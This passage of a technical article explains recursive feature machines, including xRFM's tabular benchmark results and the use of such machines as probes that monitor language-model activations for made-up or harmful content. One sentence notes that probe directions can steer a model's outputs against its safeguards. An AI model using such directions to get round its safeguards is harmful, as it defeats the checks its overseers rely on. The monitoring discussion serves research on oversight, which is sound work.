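| Gaussian support vector machine | 81.8 |
| Neural network | 79.4 |

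The gain over the fixed Laplacian kernel is 1.6 points. The random forest was the best of 179 methods in a 2014 comparison, so the table provides little evidence about newer competitors.

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) extended the recursive feature machine in *xRFM* and tested it against recent methods. xRFM first divides large data sets with a tree. At each branch, it fits a quick model to a random sample, takes the main eigenvector of the model's AGOP, and splits the data at the median along that direction. It then trains a separate recursive feature machine on each leaf (final group), which typically has up to 60,000 examples, so different leaves can rely on different features. In one synthetic example, the target depends on three features when x₀ is positive and on three others when it is not. xRFM splits on x₀ and finds the right three features on each side, whereas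 a single matrix would show all seven features as relevant without separating the two cases.

On the TALENT benchmark, xRFM had the lowest average error of 32 methods on the 100 regression tasks and ranked third on the 200 classification tasks. The other methods included boosted trees, tuned neural networks and the tabular foundation model TabPFN-v2. On the regression tasks, xRFM was also significantly more accurate than kernel ridge regression and the original recursive feature machine. On 17 larger data sets with 70,000 to 500,000 examples, it was best at regression and second at classification among the methods compared. But these results come from xRFM's developers, and unlike TabPFN-v2, xRFM needs extensive tuning.

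Beaglehole and colleagues present the AGOP as a built-in explanation. For house prices in California, its largest diagonal entry was for longitude, which they link to distance from the coast. The matrix shows that the model's output is sensitive to longitude, but not why prices vary with it. The entries also depend on units. Measuring a distance in kilometres instead of metres multiplies its slope by 1,000 and its diagonal entry by a million, so comparisons require features on a common scale. Beaglehole and colleagues say the AGOP still needs to be compared with Shapley values and other established methods.

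### Monitoring concepts inside language models

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of a text from a larger model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing the text. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) uses recursive feature machines as probes. It tests detection of made-up answers, toxicity, harmful content and untruthfulness on seven benchmarks. *Science* published a later version, covering 512 concepts, in February 2026.

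The method trains one recursive feature machine per layer on labelled texts. It projects each layer's activations onto the top eigenvectors of that layer's AGOP, then passes the projections from all layers to a final classifier. The scores are accuracy and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent on three tests for made-up content, using activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For the second test, the probes reused directions learned on the first test. In the first row, linear regression combines the layers.

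| Probe | HaluEval, questions | HaluEval, general | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machines, all layers | 93.7 | 84.6 | 68.4 |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9 | 84.0 | 66.1 |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5 | 81.8 | 61.4 |
| Recursive feature machine, best layer | 91.6 | 82.0 | 63.9 |
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0 | 78.6 | 62.6 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8 | 71.0 | 57.8 |

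Combining layers improved every type of probe on these tests, and the learned kernel itself added less. With all layers, its lead over linear regression was below one point on both HaluEval tests, and its 2.3-point lead on FAVA was smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 4 points. When each probe used only its best layer, both simpler probes beat the learned kernel on the first test.

The recursive feature machine had its clearest advantage when transferring to the second test from a single layer, where its F1 was 0.67 and logistic regression's was 0.24. The gap in accuracy was much smaller.

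The paper also reports that its probes beat GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, at judging the same texts. The comparison is unequal because the probes were trained on labelled examples from each benchmark, while GPT-4o received only instructions. The paper also lists the same accuracy and the same F1 for GPT-4o on both HaluEval tests, which may be a copying error.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the language model uses it. People can also use the directions a probe finds to steer a model's outputs, including against its safeguards. In monitoring, the kernel expansion explains exactly why the probe raised an alarm, in terms of the probe's training texts, but not why the language model wrote the flagged text.

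### What remains auditable?

Once M is known, the model is an ordinary kernel machine applied to transformed inputs, so the earlier results on uniqueness, contributions and the norm still apply, with distances measured through M. Yadav and colleagues found that recursive feature machines kept nearly all the robustness of their starting kernels, though more updates could reduce it.

The basic procedure is also reproducible because it starts from the identity matrix rather than random parameters. If the number of updates is fixed and each fit is exact, the data determine the final function.

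However, the labels now influence the kernel as well as the coefficients, so the deletion formula covers only part of an example's effect. In the two-feature case, suppose we delete (1, 1) from the model after one update:

| | Similarity of (0, 0) and (1, 2) | Prediction at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| All four examples | 0.333 | 0.829 |
| (1, 1) deleted, M held fixed | 0.333 | 0.638 |
| (1, 1) deleted, M recomputed | 0.673 | 0.251 |

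The leave-one-out formula gives the second row exactly, a fall of 0.191. Rerunning the whole procedure gives a fall of 0.578, three times as much. With only three examples, the first fit no longer separates the two features cleanly, and the AGOP has an off-diagonal entry of −0.210. The new kernel therefore makes (0, 0), which has the label −1, much more similar to (1, 2).

xRFM has more steps that depend on the data. It draws random samples to choose its splits, and uses validation data to tune its settings and decide which update to keep. An auditor needs a record of all of these to reproduce the model. An example in another leaf contributes nothing to a prediction, but deleting it can move a split and send the input to a different leaf. The output can also jump at the border between two leaves, so a certificate based on the norm is valid only within one leaf.

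The bound on average error has a similar problem, because it assumes a kernel chosen independently of the training labels. One solution is to learn M from one part of the data and fit the coefficients to the rest. M is then fixed relative to the second part, so the deletion formula is exact for the examples in that part, and the error bound applies with n equal to the number of those examples. But each step has fewer examples to learn from.
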